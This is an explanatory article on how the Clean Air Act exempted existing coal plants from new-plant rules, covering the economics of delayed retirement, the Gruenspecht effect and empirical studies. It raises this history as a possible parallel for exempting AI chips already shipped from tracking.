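# Old Power Plants Exempted from New Source Review, and What They Suggest About Exempting AI Chips Already Shipped

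## Why were old coal plants exempted from the standards for new ones?

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution in the United States, took essentially its current form in 1970, and Congress made large amendments in 1977 and 1990. The 1970 version set federal emission limits for new coal-fired power plants and left existing plants mostly to the states. Exempting existing units from a rule, or holding them to a weaker version, because they predate it is called grandfathering. It is a form of vintage-differentiated regulation, which includes any rule whose strictness depends on when a unit was built.

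Congress expected the exempt plants to wear out and close within a few decades. Many kept running, and they became the textbook case of the old-plant effect (also called new source bias), in which a rule raises the cost of replacing exempt units, so owners keep them longer and use them more heavily. A government that began to track AI chips would similarly have to decide whether to exempt those already shipped. The studies of old plants deal with boilers, so any lesson for chips is an inference.

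### Sulfur and the cost of removing it

Coal usually contains between 0.5% and 5% sulfur, which goes up the chimney as sulfur dioxide (SO2) when the coal burns. Medical studies link even short exposures to asthma and bronchitis. In the air, the gas also forms fine particles and acid rain. Coal plants released around 16 million tons of SO2 in 1990, or 70% of the US total, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), a working paper on how the exemption affected the coal fleet.

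A plant owner can cut sulfur dioxide emissions in two main ways. Switching to low-sulfur coal costs less to set up, but the deposits tend to be farther from the plants, and freight can cost more than the coal itself. The other way is to install a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from a boiler's exhaust gas. A wet scrubber sprays the gas with a liquid containing a material such as limestone, which binds the sulfur into a wet solid, while a dry scrubber uses a powder such as lime. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Air Pollution Control Technology Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that scrubbers remove 50% to 98% of the sulfur dioxide, with wet scrubbers above 90% and most dry ones below 80%.

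Scrubbers account for the larger part of the cost gap, meaning the extra cost that a rule puts on a new unit but not on an exempt one. Bialek and colleagues cite EPA estimates from 2003 of $25 million to $150 million to install a wet scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler, and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run it. For a 650-megawatt boiler, installation cost $65 million to $162 million. That is at most about $250 per kilowatt for the larger boiler, compared with as much as $1,500 for the smaller one. GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, cites a higher EPA range of $269 million to $329 million for a typical 700-megawatt unit. A scrubber also raises the fuel that a boiler burns per unit of electricity by around 2%, and its corrosive chemicals can shorten the boiler's life.

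### The rules of 1970 and 1977

Under the 1970 Act, EPA wrote New Source Performance Standards (NSPS), federal emission limits for units built or modified after a set date. For coal boilers above 73 megawatts whose construction began after August 1971, the limit was 1.2 pounds of SO2 per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from the coal. A pound of sulfur makes about two pounds of SO2, so an owner could meet the limit without pollution-control equipment by choosing low-sulfur coal. For example, coal that yields 12,000 Btu per pound meets it if it contains less than about 0.7% sulfur.

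In the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, Congress stopped owners of new plants from meeting the sulfur standard just by burning low-sulfur coal. Owners now had to remove a percentage of the sulfur their fuel would otherwise have released, however clean the fuel was. EPA's revised standard for utility boilers kept the limit of 1.2 pounds per million Btu and added a requirement to remove up to 90% of the sulfur, or 70% where emissions were already very low. A new plant burning coal that gave off 1.0 pound per million Btu would have met the first standard without any controls. Under the second, its owner still had to remove most of the sulfur, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

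The reasons for this odd-looking clean-air rule were political. *Struggling for Context* (Oren 2016), a comment by a Rutgers law professor, traces the mandate to the House of Representatives and to producers of high-sulfur coal, who feared that new plants would all switch to low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists also wanted the mandate. An appeals court later upheld EPA's standard in all respects, as Smith and Randle, one serving and one former member of EPA's policy staff, noted in a reply to academic critics.

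The 1977 amendments also created New Source Review (NSR), the permit programme for new and substantially modified large pollution sources. It applies to units built after 7 August 1977. The owner must get a permit before construction starts, and the permit sets the emission limits and the control technology. The requirements are stricter in a non-attainment area, a county whose air fails a national air-quality standard. A new plant there must match the lowest emission rate that anyone achieves in practice, and its owner must pay other polluters to cut their emissions by at least as much as the plant will add. In 2001 these offsets cost $6,000 to $7,667 per annual ton of SO2. Getting a permit is also slow. Bialek and colleagues cite an average of 496 days for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014.

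They also treat the scrubber requirement as part of NSR. Strictly speaking, it came from the revised NSPS, which applied to power plants whose construction began after September 1978, a year later than the NSR date. Before 1990, the federal rules for a large utility boiler were as follows.

| Construction began | Federal sulfur rules for the boiler | Usual way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Up to August 1971 | No NSPS and no NSR; state limits only | Whatever the state asked for |
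| August 1971 to September 1978 | 1.2 lb of SO2 per million Btu; NSR permit if built after 7 August 1977 | Low-sulfur coal |
| After September 1978 | 1.2 lb, plus removal of up to 90%; NSR permit | Scrubber |

Owners of plants in the middle group had to meet a federal limit, but most avoided both the permit and the scrubber.

### What still applied to exempt plants

Exempt plants still had limits to meet. The 1970 Act told EPA to set national standards for the concentration of pollutants in outdoor air, and told each state to draw up a plan for meeting them. States capped either the SO2 that a boiler could emit per million Btu or the sulfur in its coal, and some wrote separate limits for single counties or even single boilers. A few of these limits were expensive to meet, but most were mild compared with the federal standard for new plants. *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability*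 (Biewald, White and colleagues, 1998), a study for the national association of state utility regulators, estimated that the permitted emissions of older plants were two to six times those of new ones. An old plant could also fall under NSR if its owner made a major modification, a change that raises emissions significantly. From the 1990s, the Acid Rain Program required both old and new plants to hold an allowance for every ton of SO2 they emitted.

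The state plans could in principle have made the federal exemption nearly harmless, but they did not. *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), the transcript of a panel discussion among lawyers and former officials, gives several reasons. Some states wrote strict limits for old plants and then failed to enforce them. In the few cases that reached court, judges tended to give the plant a later deadline. Owners also built tall chimneys, which lowered the concentration at ground level nearby but sent the same gas to the next state. Congress tried to restrict the practice in 1977 but never required owners to take down existing chimneys. As late as 2010, about 40% of Americans lived in an area that failed at least one of the national standards.

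### The retirements that Congress expected

Before the 1970 Clean Air Act, coal plants were generally expected to have an economically useful life of 30 years, according to *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the New York University lawyers Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke. Bialek and colleagues (Revesz is one of them) report the same assumption for 1977. They quote Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, who predicted at a hearing on NSR that most of the 200 coal plants then more than twenty years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years".

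There is less written evidence of what Congress assumed about old plants than later writers suggest. Biewald and colleagues found little in the legislation that directly addresses the question, so they relied largely on interviews. Thomas Jorling, a lawyer for the Senate committee that drafted the 1970 Act, told them it was implicit that old plants would be replaced within their normal operating lifetimes. David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped shape the 1977 amendments and agreed with Jorling.

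Not everyone assumed a 30-year life for power plants. In 1982 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, wrote that most electric plants run for about 50 years, and it expected existing ones to operate through 2010. If 50 years was normal, a plant built in 1965 would have lasted until 2015 without an exemption, and the long lives of old plants are much less surprising. But the office also noted that the stricter treatment of new plants discouraged companies from replacing old ones, so its 50-year figure may already include some of the exemption's effect.

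Bialek and colleagues estimate that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, when even the youngest of them was over 40 years old. Revesz and Lienke report that in 2012 more than three-quarters of the coal fleet's capacity was over 30 years old, and close to a fifth was over 50.

These old units mattered for air quality. GAO looked at 3,443 generating units that burned coal, gas or oil in 2010 and grouped them by whether they had begun operating by the end of 1978.

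| Share of the 2010 total, fossil-fuel units | Units from 1978 or earlier | Units after 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 45% | 55% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 75% | 25% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 64% | 36% |
| Carbon dioxide | 54% | 46% |

The older group emitted 3.6 times as much SO2 per unit of electricity as the newer group. An earlier GAO report, *Air Pollution*, put the ratio at two to one in 2002, with the dividing line at 1972. The exemption does not explain the whole difference, because coal supplied 93% of the older group's electricity, while many of the newer units burned natural gas, which contains hardly any sulfur. Coal units alone make a better comparison, and 26% of the older ones had sulfur controls, compared with 63% of the newer ones. GAO also sorted units by when they started operating, while the law uses the date of construction, so a few exempt plants are probably counted as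 newer.

### Why lawmakers chose the exemption

The official reason was cost. The Senate committee argued in 1970 that requiring high performance was cheaper at new plants, because their designers could still choose the site and equipment. An engineer can leave room for a scrubber in a new plant, but an old plant may need expensive rebuilding to fit one. Nobody in the later debate seriously disputes this. Even Revesz and Lienke say that Congress should not have immediately held old and new plants to the same standard.

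Fairness was another reason for the exemption. An owner who built a plant when the law set no emission limits had some claim not to have the rules changed partway through the plant's life. Critics reply that investors aren't compensated for falling demand or new technology, and that a change in the law is the same sort of risk. Biewald and colleagues' point that the claim weakens with time seems more useful. A third of the coal plants operating in 1996 dated from before 1960, and many of their owners had had ample time to recover the original investment. Fairness can justify an exemption that lasts some years, but it is hard to justify a permanent one on those grounds.

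Economists tend to look to politics for the explanation. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, argues that a pollution standard raises the price of a product when firms meet it partly by producing less. If the standard is not too severe, the price settles above average cost and existing firms earn extra profit. New competitors would normally enter and compete that profit away, but a rule that costs newcomers more keeps them out. Existing firms therefore have a reason to ask for such a rule, and those with no plans to expand have the strongest reason. The rule appeals to legislators because the cost falls on factories that have not been built yet, and so have no workers to vote against it. Stavins mentions California's car owners, who organised in the 1960s and defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars. Future buyers of new cars had no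 such lobby.

That theory is about regulation in general, and the reason for the 1970 exemption is disputed. Revesz and Lienke, in *Struggling for Air* (2016), call the exemption the tragic flaw of the Act. They attribute it to an honest mistake by Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who led the drafting and saw little point in fighting over old plants that seemed close to retirement. Their main evidence that Congress could have done otherwise is the Clean Water Act of 1972, which set federal standards for existing polluters, loose at first and tighter later. William Bumpers, a lawyer whose clients included coal-plant owners, told the 2016 panel that requiring controls on every major source in 1970 would have been politically impossible. He also thought it would have been wasteful, since many of those sources were not causing any violation.

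Oren raises a different objection, that Congress was not excusing old plants at all. The 1970 Act centred on health-based air standards, which areas in violation had to meet within three years, and the Senate committee wrote that existing sources should comply or close. Congress added federal limits on new plants for a narrow purpose, to keep industry from moving to places with clean air and lax rules. Nixon administration officials had warned that this would happen without the limits, and the prospect alarmed labour unions in northern cities. Existing plants could not move, so this reason for the limits did not apply to them.

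He adds that Muskie could hardly have gone further, because the chairmen of the full committees in both the Senate and the House came from West Virginia, a coal state. Old coal plants also did not look like a lasting problem in 1970. Some utilities were switching to oil because it was cheaper, and others were planning nuclear plants. The oil embargo of 1973 and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 upset those forecasts. Regulating existing sources was a much smaller step in the Clean Water Act, because federal agencies were already running a permit programme for existing dischargers when Congress passed it.

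Oren seems to have the better argument about 1970, though he concedes that the exemption almost certainly led utilities to run plants past 30 years, chiefly because new plants needed scrubbers. His defence does not cover 1977. By then the embargo had happened, many states had dropped their ambitious targets, and Congress knew what kind of equipment it was about to require. For 1977 he argues only that Muskie was not responsible for the scrubber mandate. Until then the exemption had saved the owner of an old plant roughly the extra price of low-sulfur coal. Afterwards it saved the cost of a scrubber, and Congress set no end date for it.

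## Why would an exemption keep an old plant running longer?

The cost of a scrubber gave companies a reason to put off replacing an exempt boiler. The exemption also affects companies with no plans to build, because the cost of a new plant influences the price of electricity, and old plants sell their electricity at the same price. Stavins explains this with a simple model from the economists Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady (1988), which applies to any long-lived machine.

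### When an owner retires a machine

Suppose that a machine costs M to buy and earns a net revenue of NR each year, which is its sales minus fuel, wages and other running costs. The owner also pays for upkeep, C(t), which rises with the machine's age t. If the interest rate is r and the machine lasts T years, a firm will buy it when

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

The left-hand side adds up what the machine earns after upkeep over its life, counting later years for less because of interest.

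Once a firm owns a machine, the purchase price no longer affects the decision to keep it. The decision depends on this year's net revenue, this year's upkeep, and the value of the replacement that the old machine is delaying. If the owner plans a series of machines, one after another, and the whole series is worth Π, the best time to retire each one is when NR − C(T) = rΠ, where NR is annual net revenue, C(T) is annual upkeep at age T, and r is the interest rate. The right-hand side is the interest lost by delaying the next machine for a year. In a competitive industry, firms keep buying machines until the last one only just pays for itself, so Π is zero and delay costs nothing. The owner then keeps the machine until upkeep has risen to equal net revenue.

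Suppose a rule makes new machines more expensive but exempts existing ones. At the old net revenue, a new machine no longer pays for itself, so firms buy fewer. Output becomes scarcer, and its price rises until new machines are worth buying again. Exempt machines make the same product, so they earn the higher price without the extra cost. It therefore takes longer for their upkeep costs to reach their net revenue, and their owners retire them later. This happens even if the owner of an exempt machine never intended to replace it, as long as somebody else is buying new ones.

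### A worked example

Leave out interest for the moment, and let upkeep start at zero and rise by c every year. The owner retires the machine when upkeep, which is then cT, equals net revenue. So what the machine earns after upkeep falls in a straight line from cT when new to zero at retirement, and adds up to cT²/2 over its life. Competition makes that total equal to the purchase price M, which gives

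T = √(2M/c)

As an illustration, if M is 100 and c is 0.222, the machine lasts 30 years, the life many people in the 1970s expected of a coal plant. Its net revenue is 6.67 a year.

A rule that adds 25 to the price of a new machine raises the life of both new and exempt machines to 33.5 years. Suppose the rule also adds 0.5 a year to the running cost of new machines, as a scrubber would. Firms will buy new machines only if the price of the product rises enough to cover this cost. Owners of exempt machines get the higher price without the added cost, so they keep those machines for 35.8 years, while new ones still last 33.5.

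| Rule for new machines | Net revenue of an exempt machine, per year | Life of an exempt machine | Value of an exempt machine aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.67 | 30 years | 11.1 |
| Purchase price up by 25 | 7.45 | 33.5 years | 20.4 |
| Purchase price up by 25, running cost up by 0.5 a year | 7.95 | 35.8 years | 27.7 |

The last column shows what a 20-year-old machine will earn, after upkeep, in the years it has left. When new machines carry both extra costs, the old one is worth two and a half times as much as before, although the machine itself hasn't changed. *Retiring Old Capital to Foster Decarbonization* (Sallee, 2023) makes the same point about energy equipment in general, that a rule on new equipment raises the asset value of the old. The owner cannot transfer that extra value to a new machine. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) models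 the choices of boiler owners, and in its model a plant that replaces its boiler permanently loses its exempt status.

The machine's life is proportional to the square root of its purchase price, so a 25% higher price lengthens its life by only 12%, from 30 years to 33.5. A new machine would have to cost 2.8 times as much to stretch that life to 50 years through the purchase price alone. Interest makes the effect somewhat larger. At an interest rate of 5%, with upkeep adjusted so that the machine still lasts 30 years without the rule, the 25% increase gives a life of 34.5 years, and a life of 50 years would need a price 2.2 times as high. In a model like this, the exemption can easily add several years to a plant's life but is unlikely to add twenty.

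That conclusion depends on upkeep rising by the same amount each year. In the example, one extra unit of net revenue keeps an old machine going for 4.5 more years. If upkeep rose by only 0.05 a year once the machine was old, the same unit would keep it going for 20 years. Industrial equipment may be closer to the second case. A study published by C2ES (2002), a climate-policy group, found that regularly maintained equipment often lasts decades longer than its rated lifetime. If upkeep rises that slowly, a modest cost gap could delay retirement by a long time. The study also found that firms often invest in new equipment only to capture new markets, and that better technology rarely prompts them to retire old plants. This fits poorly with the model, in which the cost of a new machine influences every retirement.

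An exemption also gives owners a reason to spend more on upkeep throughout a machine's life, because an exempt machine is worth more. Stavins notes that this would strengthen the effect. Power plant owners could do this only up to a point, because a large enough overhaul could count as a major modification and end the exemption.

### When new plants do not set the price

The argument so far assumes that the cost of new plants sets the price of the product. If there is more than enough capacity already, nobody needs a new machine, and the price can fall well below what a new one would require. Suppose that spare capacity holds net revenue at 6 in the example. Owners then retire their machines after 27 years, whether a new one costs 100 or 125, and the exemption makes no difference. (An owner who expects shortages to return might hold on for longer, because the exempt machine would then earn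 the higher price.)

American utilities were in a similar position in the mid-1980s. *Why consider life extension*, a 1985 paper from the utility Cincinnati Gas and Electric, described adequate reserve capacity and slow growth in demand. It predicted that the industry would probably spend more on existing plants than on new ones for the next five to seven years. Extending a plant's life cost $100 to $300 per kilowatt, and the best candidates were coal units built 25 to 30 years earlier. A company with plenty of capacity might well have extended an old plant's life even if a new plant had needed no scrubber.

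How much an exemption extends an old plant's life also depends on what kind of plant, if any, would replace it, as Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) point out in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*. They cite a 2001 estimate by the consultancy ICF that complying with the rules costs a new coal boiler 0.73 to 0.98 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly all of it for the scrubber. For a 500-megawatt plant running 6,000 hours a year, that is $22 million to $29 million a year. A gas plant needs no scrubber, so if gas is the alternative, most of the exemption's cost advantage disappears.

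The exemption's value also depends on the rules in surrounding counties. Electricity can be sent across county lines, so a new plant in a county with lenient rules can replace an old one in a county with strict rules. The exemption is therefore worth less to the old plant's owner if a nearby county has lenient rules, and it is worth most where all the surrounding counties are strict too.

### Why exempt plants may also run for more hours

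A cost gap can also raise an exempt plant's utilization, the hours its boiler runs in a year. Once a company has built its plants, the construction costs are sunk, so each day it has reason to run the plants with the lowest running costs first and start the others as demand rises.

A scrubber adds to those running costs. For a 100-megawatt boiler that runs 6,000 hours a year, the EPA estimates given earlier come to between $1.30 and $3.30 per megawatt-hour, though some of that, such as staff, costs the same no matter how much the boiler runs. Suppose that a new boiler burns $20 of coal per megawatt-hour and an older, less efficient one burns $21. If running a scrubber adds $2 to the new boiler's costs, the old boiler is cheaper to run. The company needs both on a hot afternoon, but at night it may need only one, and it will run the old one.

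Stavins describes utilities running their old plants at full capacity and turning down the scrubbed ones in seasons and at times of day when demand is low. He cites a statistical study by Timothy Stanton (1993) that found this pattern. This is perverse because the company has already paid for the scrubber and then leaves it idle. Exempt plants can be used more heavily as long as some scrubbed plants already exist, even if no one is building new ones. So the heavier use can continue in years of spare capacity, when the exemption no longer delays retirement.

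### How a stricter rule can increase pollution

If exempt units are dirtier than new ones, keeping them longer adds pollution. The economist Howard Gruenspecht showed in a 1981 doctoral dissertation and a 1982 paper that this added pollution can outweigh the reductions from cleaner new units, so tightening the rule can raise total emissions for some years. Economists often call the tendency to keep exempt plants running longer the Gruenspecht effect. His 1982 paper was about cars, although later writers sometimes say it was about power plants.

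The surprising result requires new units to be cleaner than old ones even without the rule. For example, a fleet of 300 machines, ten of each age, emits 3,000 tons a year if each machine emits 10 tons. Without a rule, ten machines wear out each year and owners replace each one with a newer design that emits 4 tons, so total emissions fall by 60 tons a year. If a rule limits new machines to 1 ton and raises their costs as in the last row of the table, exempt machines last 35.8 years instead of 30, so owners replace nothing for almost six years. After that, emissions fall by 90 tons a year.

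In this example, emissions stay higher with the rule than without it for about 17 years, and the total emitted since the rule began stays higher for about 31 years. If the newer design had emitted 8 tons without a rule, emissions would have been higher for only about seven and a half years. If new machines would have been as dirty as the old ones without the rule, the rule would never have raised emissions.

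The same logic applies to cars. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, model owners of ageing cars who each face a random repair bill and pay it only if the repaired car is worth more than the bill. A tighter standard makes new cars more expensive, which pushes up the price of used ones, so owners repair cars that they would otherwise have scrapped. Jacobsen and colleagues believe that theirs is the first formal proof of this, though Stavins refers to a detailed theoretical model in Gruenspecht's dissertation. They add that if buyers can do without a car, the whole market shrinks, so the number of used cars may fall even though their share of the fleet still rises. This caveat matters for power plants too.

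Gruenspecht also estimated the effect of the 1981 American standards for new cars, which covered carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He combined statistical estimates of how buyers and owners respond to prices with a separate estimate of the standards' cost. By his calculation, new car sales fell by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. After six years, emissions of all three were lower than they would have been without the standards. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons 15% lower. He calculated that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would have done better than either the standards or no standards.

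Later research on cars suggests that the effect usually reduces a rule's benefit but seldom reverses it. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem studied American vehicle registrations and used-car prices from 1999 to 2009. A rise in the petrol price makes fuel-efficient used cars more valuable and inefficient ones less valuable, and they used these changes to measure how a car's value affects scrapping. A 1% rise in value reduced the rate at which owners scrapped a car by about 0.7%. From this they calculated that 13% to 16% of the fuel that a fuel-economy standard should save is lost because owners keep old cars for longer. Jacobsen and colleagues put the benefits of the exhaust standards of the 2000s and 2010s at 10 to 15 times their costs.

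Heutel found that a stricter standard for new boilers would reduce investment in them without raising emissions. When he simulated looser standards from 1985 onwards, companies built more new boilers, but emissions rose because the extra boilers burned coal instead of cleaner oil or gas. Gruenspecht's result only holds if the new units that a rule discourages are clean, and in Heutel's simulation they often weren't.

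### Where the effect should be largest

Stavins suggests five things that should make the old-plant effect worse, and says they still need careful measurement. One is a long natural life. In the example above, a 25% higher price adds 12% to a machine's life, however long that life is. That would add about six years for a coal plant, which Sallee reports typically retires at about 50 years, and a year and a half for a water heater, which lasts 13. Stavins thought the problem was growing for cars, because their average life had nearly doubled in twenty-five years.

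Sallee also expects more harm where technology is improving quickly, because each extra year of running an old unit instead of a much cleaner new one adds more pollution. He adds that when pollution is free, owners already keep old equipment longer than they should, and fast progress widens that gap even without an exemption. But progress can also shorten the delay if new machines are more productive as well as cleaner, because old ones then become uncompetitive sooner. This can be modeled as faster wear: doubling c in the example cuts the machine's life from 30 years to 21, and the extra 25 on the price then adds 2.5 years instead of 3.5.

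The effect is also worse for units that get dirtier with age. Catalytic converters wear out, for example, so an old car pollutes more than it did when new. In Colorado inspection data from 2014, Jacobsen and colleagues found that cars more than ten years old produced 70% to 80% of the fleet's air pollution. Cars' carbon dioxide emissions per mile do not rise with age, because cars have no equipment for removing carbon dioxide that could wear out.

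The model assumes competition, but in the 1970s most American power companies were regulated monopolies. State commissions set their prices and typically let them recover the cost of pollution controls from customers. A company that can pass on the cost of a scrubber has less reason to avoid buying one, so the model probably overstates the exemption's effect for that period. Stavins expected the effect to grow as some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. He proposed comparing retirements in those states with retirements elsewhere, but warned that states may have opened their markets because their old system was performing badly.

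The last factor is whether the rule demands particular equipment, which can be costly even for a unit that is already clean. Stavins cites work by Byron Swift on gas turbines that supply both heat and electricity. New Source Review required pollution controls on these turbines although they emitted very little, at a cost of more than $25,000 per ton removed. The same reduction would have cost 25 to 75 times less at existing plants. It is hard to tell how much of the deterrent came from the equipment requirement and how much from the exemption for older plants.

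Rules can also reduce the bias, or even reverse it. The 1990 amendments set a less demanding nitrogen oxide standard for companies that adopted controls early, which gave them a reason to invest sooner. The Acid Rain Program's allowances also narrowed the cost gap between old and new plants, because an exempt boiler without a scrubber needed far more allowances than a new one with a scrubber. The program covered mainly large coal plants in the late 1990s and all the major ones from 2000. Bushnell and Wolfram conclude that the allowances reduced the bias towards old plants, at least for sulfur dioxide.

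## What did the first studies of plant age and pollution find?

Congress exempted every existing coal plant at once, so nobody could compare exempt plants with similar plants that had lost the exemption. The economists who first tried to measure the exemption's effect instead compared regions with stricter and looser sulfur rules. If strict rules made new plants more expensive, companies in those regions should have built fewer of them and kept their old ones longer, which might have raised emissions.

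### Power companies in the 1970s

In *Capital turnover and marketable pollution rights*, Maloney and Brady (1988) tested their model of plant replacement on data from 1974 to 1979, comparing regions and following investment over time. After allowing for other influences, they found that companies invested significantly less in new plants where air rules were stricter. They then related the strictness of the rules to sulfur dioxide emissions. In a passage that Stavins quotes, they concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had been "detrimental to the improvement of the environment".

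Six years is a short time for studying machines that last for decades. The period also ended before any boiler that needed a scrubber under the 1978 standard could have been running, so the cost gap was much smaller than it later became.

The data may also start too late. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021) collected records of virtually every American fossil-fuel power plant from 1938 to 1994, partly because utilities may have begun to adjust before Congress passed the 1970 Act. They found large and lasting productivity losses at coal plants in non-attainment areas, which they would have substantially underestimated without the early records. They measured productivity, not plant age, but a study of age that begins in 1974 could be biased for the same reason.

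Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 privately owned utilities over a longer period, 1969 to 1983. Strict rules may lead companies to keep old plants, but a state may also tighten its rules because its plants are old and dirty. Nelson and colleagues therefore estimated plant age, regulation and emissions together, using three-stage least squares, a technique for sets of equations in which the outcome of one feeds into another. They found that regulation raised the average age of a utility's plants by 3.29 years, or 24.6%, though Stavins gives the figure as "more than 22 percent." The first estimate implies an average age of about 13 years without regulation and nearly 17 with it.

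The average age of a fleet can rise without old plants living longer, because a fleet with no additions or retirements gets a year older every year. A company that stopped building for a little over three years would raise the average age of its plants by about as much as Nelson and colleagues found, without postponing any retirements. They also found that stricter regulation led companies to delay new plants. It is unclear how much of the 3.29-year increase came from old plants closing later.

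Their results on pollution were less discouraging than Maloney and Brady's. The age of a utility's plants had no statistically significant effect on its emissions. They estimated that emissions would have been 34.6% higher without regulation, so the rules reduced sulfur dioxide even though they made the fleet older.

Stavins suggests one reason age made so little difference. Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee found in 1987 that the fuel efficiency of coal plants improved through the 1960s but levelled off in the 1970s, and may have fallen at some new units. If emissions followed fuel efficiency, plants from the 1970s were not much cleaner than slightly older ones.

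Heutel's estimates for coal boilers between 1985 and 1995 suggest another reason. Among boilers with the same equipment and type of coal, one that was 10% older emitted only about 1.3% more sulfur dioxide per unit of fuel. At that rate, the ageing that Nelson and colleagues measured would have added around 3% to emissions, which would be hard to detect with 44 companies. A scrubber cut a boiler's emission rate by about 73%, and low-sulfur coal by about 65%. Keeping an old boiler did the most harm when its replacement would have had a scrubber, which hardly any new boilers were required to have before the early 1980s.

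The evidence that utilities favoured old plants over scrubbed ones when demand was low comes from a four-page article, Stanton's *Capacity utilization and new source bias* (1993). Heutel reports that boilers built after 1970 ran much more intensively than older ones, and that the oldest tenth of boilers turned 84.0% of their fuel's energy into steam, compared with 86.4% for the youngest tenth. These data are compatible with Stanton's result, because old boilers would run less than new ones under any rules, and an exemption can raise their hours and still leave them well below those of a new boiler. Raw data therefore cannot show whether the exemption had this effect.

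### Printing, paint and chemicals

Some states exempted existing factories from their rules on toxic air pollutants and others did not, which allowed a comparison that was not possible for power plants. Levinson (1999), in *Grandfather regulations, new source bias, and state air toxics regulations*, used this difference to study commercial printers and paint manufacturers. According to Heutel, Levinson found no significant difference between the two groups of states in the age of these businesses' capital.

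This tests an exemption more directly than comparing strict regions with lenient ones, so the result deserves some weight. But it covers only two industries, and a small cost gap would produce only a small effect. Toxics rules may have added little to the price of a printing press, while a scrubber could add much more to that of a coal boiler.

Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, did find longer survival. They used Census records of individual plants from 1963 to 1992 in four industries: organic chemicals, plastics, metal containers and wood furniture. All four emit compounds that help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Since 1978, EPA has classified every county each year by whether it meets the national ozone standard. In counties that do not meet it, called non-attainment counties, new plants face the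 strict NSR requirements, while existing plants need only the controls their owners can reasonably afford, often after long negotiations.

Becker and Henderson estimated in a 1997 working paper that non-attainment status reduced the expected number of new plants by 40% to 50%. In the version published in 2000, *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, they estimated a reduction of 26% to 45%. Large plants that predated the rules benefited from the exemption. Stavins reports that in organic chemicals, the exemption raised survival rates and kept otherwise unprofitable plants in business, which slowed improvements in air quality.

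The study has two advantages over the early work on power plants. Its records begin before the federal rules, which gives a benchmark for how long plants used to survive. It also deals with a bias in simple comparisons between counties. Counties often fail the ozone standard because they have always been good places to build factories, so researchers who ignore that history can miss the deterrent effect of the rules.

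But the fall in new plants mostly reflects a change in where companies built. Many of the plants missing from non-attainment counties probably opened in counties with cleaner air, so the national number of new plants fell by less than the 26% to 45% drop in non-attainment counties.

Enforcement also created an unwritten exemption for smaller plants. Becker and Henderson learned from interviews in Rhode Island that regulators concentrated on the biggest polluters and inspected smaller plants once or twice a decade, or never. Industries shifted towards small, single-plant firms. In their published study, Becker and Henderson count both this shift and the formal exemption among the causes of environmental damage.

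### Simulating the end of the exemption

Every American power plant in these studies operated under a Clean Air Act that included the exemption. In a 2011 paper, Heutel estimated what would have happened without it. He built a model of a boiler owner's decisions, fitted it to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, and then changed the rules in the model.

Each year the owner decides whether to keep the boiler, replace it with a new coal boiler, or replace it with one that burns oil or gas. The owner of a coal boiler can also add a scrubber or buy low-sulfur coal. The year's profit is

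A·f(v, m, b) − F − G − p·m − u·τ·(e/m)

Here f is the revenue of a boiler of age v and type b (coal or not) that burns an amount of fuel m, and A is a random factor for good and bad years. F is the price of a replacement boiler and G the price of a scrubber, each counted only in the year the owner buys one. If the owner uses low-sulfur coal, p is its extra price per unit of fuel. The last term represents the federal standard as a charge τ on emissions per unit of fuel, e/m, where u is 0 for exempt boilers and 1 for all others, including replacements.

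Heutel estimated the model in three steps:

1. He used regressions to find how emissions depend on age, fuel, scrubbers and type of coal.
2. He estimated how revenue depends on age from the amount of fuel that boilers of different ages burned.
3. Six numbers remained, including the charge and the costs of boilers and scrubbers. He tried values for these, simulated a fleet of boilers, and compared it with the real one on such things as the share with scrubbers and the share scrapped at each age. A computer adjusted the values until the two fleets matched as closely as possible.

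The estimated charge was clearly above zero, which means exempt and non-exempt boilers behaved differently. Heutel then simulated several changes, all starting in 1985.

| Change in 1985 | Effect on replacement | Sulfur dioxide in 1995, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption abolished | 350 more boilers scrapped in the first year, mostly for oil or gas | 60% lower |
| Exemption kept, charge 10% higher | About 40 fewer replaced with coal boilers | 10% lower |
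| Exemption kept, charge 10% lower | About 50 more replaced with coal boilers | 4% higher |

When the charge rose, owners of exempt boilers scrapped fewer of them because the exemption was worth more, while owners of boilers already under the standard scrapped more to get cleaner ones. Exempt boilers made up 87% of all boilers in 1985, so total scrapping fell.

Abolishing the exemption has by far the largest effect, but that result depends heavily on how the charge works. When Heutel applied it to total emissions instead of emissions per unit of fuel, abolishing the exemption cut sulfur dioxide by only about 5%, because owners could reduce the charge by running their boilers less. He has a good argument for charging per unit of fuel in his main version, since the federal standards have always limited emissions per unit of heat. The result depended much less on whether owners could switch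 between coal and other fuels. When they could not, emissions still fell by about 55%, and the number of scrubbers roughly quadrupled.

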